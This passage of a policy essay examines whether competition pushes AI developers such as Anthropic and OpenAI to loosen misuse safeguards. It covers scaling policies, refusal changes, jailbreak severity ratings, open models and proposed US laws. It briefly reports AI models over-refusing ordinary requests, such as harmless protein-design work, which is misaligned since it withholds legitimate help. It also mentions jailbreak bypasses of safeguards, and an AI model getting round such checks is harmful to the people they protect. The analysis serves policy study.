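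People sometimes cite a separate change Anthropic made in February 2026 as proof that competition weakened its safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Semafor reports that an executive saw little sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

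That statement directly links the change to competition, but the change concerned pausing AI development and did not loosen a safeguard in any product. The original commitment also covered deployment, though, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the new policy as allowing Anthropic to release a potentially unsafe model if another company has already done so. Even on that reading, competition had not yet made Anthropic's products more permissive. Less than four months after the change, the company launched Fable 5 with its strictest safeguards so far.

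Written policies are an imperfect guide to what companies will do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that developers' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. In a commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, thezvi expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed the threshold.

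### Which changes pass the test?

The table applies the three conditions to the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Change | Did protection fall? | Did it follow a rival's move? | Is there a public link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI relaxes rules on sensitive topics, February 2025 | For some content | Possibly | No |
| OpenAI allows more kinds of images, March 2025 | For some content | Yes | No |
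| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its framework, April 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026 | Not in its products | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic offers Fable without data storage, September 2026 | Yes, for eligible customers | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic loosens safeguards in updated models, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No, it rose | – | – |

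In February 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to encourage ChatGPT to discuss controversial subjects instead of avoiding them. OpenAI also removed some warnings that users' messages might break its rules. It presented these changes as giving users more freedom.

A month later, OpenAI released a new image generator with fewer restrictions. ChatGPT could now depict public figures and, in educational or neutral contexts, hateful symbols. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, described this as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm.

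The timing of OpenAI's loosening is consistent with competitive pressure, because xAI's Grok had been generating images of politicians with few restrictions since August 2024. But OpenAI did not cite Grok as a reason, and it had other motives, since users found the old refusals annoying and conservatives had accused AI companies of censorship.

Jang's explanation suggests that the safeguards became more precise, but that can explain only part of the change. If ChatGPT refuses every picture of a politician, nobody can use it to make a misleading one. Allowing most of these pictures helps satirists and teachers, but probably lets some misleading ones through. Protection against misleading pictures therefore fell, even if the benefits justified the change.

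At about the same time, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had previously treated models' ability to change people's beliefs as one of its main risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead address this risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. This reason is unrelated to competitors, although the competitor clause appeared in the same document.

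Anthropic's interim offer of Fable without data storage comes closest to showing that a permissive rival made a developer loosen its safeguards. The offer reduced monitoring of eligible customers soon after OpenAI announced a rival system, and Anthropic had already warned that its storage rule could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt similar rules. But Anthropic has not said that it made the change because of OpenAI.

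Anthropic released looser models in September after customers complained about refusals. Competition may have made those complaints more urgent, since an annoyed customer could switch to OpenAI. Without tests of the old and new safeguards against the same attacks, it is unclear how much of the change came from looser safeguards and how much from more precise ones.

Critics can also force a developer to change its safeguards when no rival has changed its own. Goldman reports that accusations of "secret sabotage" led Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development visible. The company kept restricting this work, so the episode is poor evidence that it loosened its safeguards.

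There is less evidence about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as US and European legal deadlines approached. xAI tightened Grok's image restrictions in January 2026, after a public scandal. FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weak safeguards in July, but showing that their developers had loosened them would require an earlier result from the same test. Neither Google nor Meta has publicly linked a reduction in its safeguards to a rival.

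### Companies that stayed strict

Fable 5's launch is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Anthropic blocked common professional work such as penetration testing and exploit development, even though customers already had less restricted alternatives, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic said it would block this work until it could better ensure that only people it trusted had access.

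One possible reason is that few models matched Fable 5 at other tasks. A writer at Stratechery found that it made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 feel "small and dumb". In the incentive example, a quality advantage this large would keep the loss of customers well below 20%. If this is the reason, Anthropic might face more pressure to loosen its safeguards as competitors catch up.

OpenAI also became stricter, saying in September 2026 that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch since February. In OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company expected the new safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber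 tools* (2026).

OpenAI introduced these restrictions in the same month that Anthropic loosened some of its own, which suggests that companies do not simply copy their most permissive serious rival. Astra's ability seems to have mattered more. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, and the company's framework requires stronger safeguards for such models.

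OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer, while Anthropic, its main rival, saw no current need to pause, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power those models use. This monitoring targets unauthorized behavior by the models, so the figure does not measure the cost of misuse safeguards. But OpenAI's response shows that it would accept delays and higher computing costs after a serious incident, even if a competitor did not pause.

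Recent events had also made weak safeguards look riskier for developers. OpenAI had just dealt with the Hugging Face break-in, and the US government had taken Fable 5 offline over a single reported bypass. In the incentive example, a company that expects to bear more of the harm has more reason to keep a safeguard when rivals are permissive.

### Open models as permanent rivals

Downloadable models would put pressure on developers even if every major AI company agreed to strict safeguards. Nobody can recall these models once people have copied them, so customers would still have a permissive alternative.

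Not all open models are permissive as released. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused harmless protein-design requests. A business that wants fewer refusals may have to choose its open model carefully or modify it.

Loosening safeguards would not help closed developers much against open models. A customer who wants no restrictions will still prefer an open model it can modify, even if a closed developer removes half of its model's refusals. Price is a bigger problem. If open models are 90% cheaper, a task that costs $10 on a closed model costs $1 on an open one, and removing a classifier with a 1% overhead would reduce that $9 difference by at most 10 cents.

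Stratechery describes a more serious commercial threat from open developers, mostly in China. They train their models on the answers of leading models, a practice called distillation, and offer free alternatives that may soon be good enough to compete with models on which AI companies spend billions of dollars. Closed developers therefore have a reason to block distillation, so competition from open models can lead to stricter safeguards as well as looser ones.

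Attackers are using open models too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

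The agency's report supports the argument that a strict company cannot prevent all misuse alone. It does not show that attackers chose open models because closed ones refused them, since the low price of open models would attract them anyway. The trade in resold access also suggests that some attackers still want closed models, perhaps because those models are more capable.

Strict safeguards are most useful for tasks that open models cannot yet do. Suppose a closed model can find a type of flaw that open models will be able to find six months later. If the developer restricts that ability to trusted security teams, those teams have six months to fix such flaws before attackers can easily look for them. Once open models catch up, the same restriction mainly slows defenders. But loosening it then could still help attackers if the closed model is faster or easier to use.

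### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In the two-company example, both developers would be better off if a common rule made them keep the safeguard. Anthropic has proposed two kinds of common standard: a shared scale for rating jailbreaks and government rules for all leading developers.

It began drafting the scale in June 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four questions:

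- How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can attackers learn the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the rating is 0 regardless of the other answers. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same result today would rate 0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

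This makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but it makes the ratings depend on rivals' safeguards. If a competitor releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers gain a new tool, and a jailbreak of a stricter model may then be rated lower. The stricter company could therefore have less reason to fix the jailbreak.

The scale also does not set a minimum level of protection. A company could agree that a jailbreak deserved a 3 and still take months to fix it, but a common rating would make such delays easier to criticize. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers dispute how serious reported jailbreaks are, set their own deadlines for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system, but a voluntary scale has little effect on companies that ignore it.

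FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards comes closer to a common minimum. It lists attacks that a leading model should withstand and relies only on defenses that other developers already use and have shown to work in real products, so a developer cannot easily argue that the standard is technically impossible. The standard is voluntary too, but FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

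### Laws that apply to every developer

Anthropic wants governments to write safety rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly asks governments to set security requirements for developers, businesses that build products on their models, and services that host models. Including hosting services matters because many customers use open models through them instead of running the models themselves.

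Both companies have an interest in such rules because they already pay for extensive safeguards, and requiring rivals to do the same would remove a competitive disadvantage. Smaller developers might struggle with fixed costs such as staffing a safeguards team. Requirements that are stricter for more capable models would reduce this problem.

California and EU rules already apply to OpenAI, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets them. The framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. If regulators enforced such a limit strictly, OpenAI would have to respect it even if the competitor clause in its own policy allowed weaker safeguards. But OpenAI still decides much of what counts as acceptable.

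By December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, none of which has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would add | Possible effect on permissive rivals |
|---|---|---|
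| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The government could block the most dangerous models, but smaller differences in safeguards would remain |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Rivals would have to pass the same review |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Developers would bear more of some kinds of harm |

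Liability would change the incentive directly. If each developer in the two-company example had to pay for more than 22% of the harm, instead of 10%, it would keep the safeguard whatever its rival did. However, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions by models. It might not apply when a customer deliberately uses a model to attack someone, which is the harm misuse safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months.

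The MONITOR Act could set a more direct minimum, but its effect would depend on the standard for approval. If the regulator considered only marginal risk, one permissive model already on the market could make approval easier for others. A fixed standard would avoid this, though it might keep a model off the market even when similar help was already available elsewhere.

US law has limited power over foreign developers whose models people can download. Congress could restrict how American companies use or host such models. The November report by two House committee chairs recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban could keep the models out of some American businesses, but an attacker abroad could still run them.
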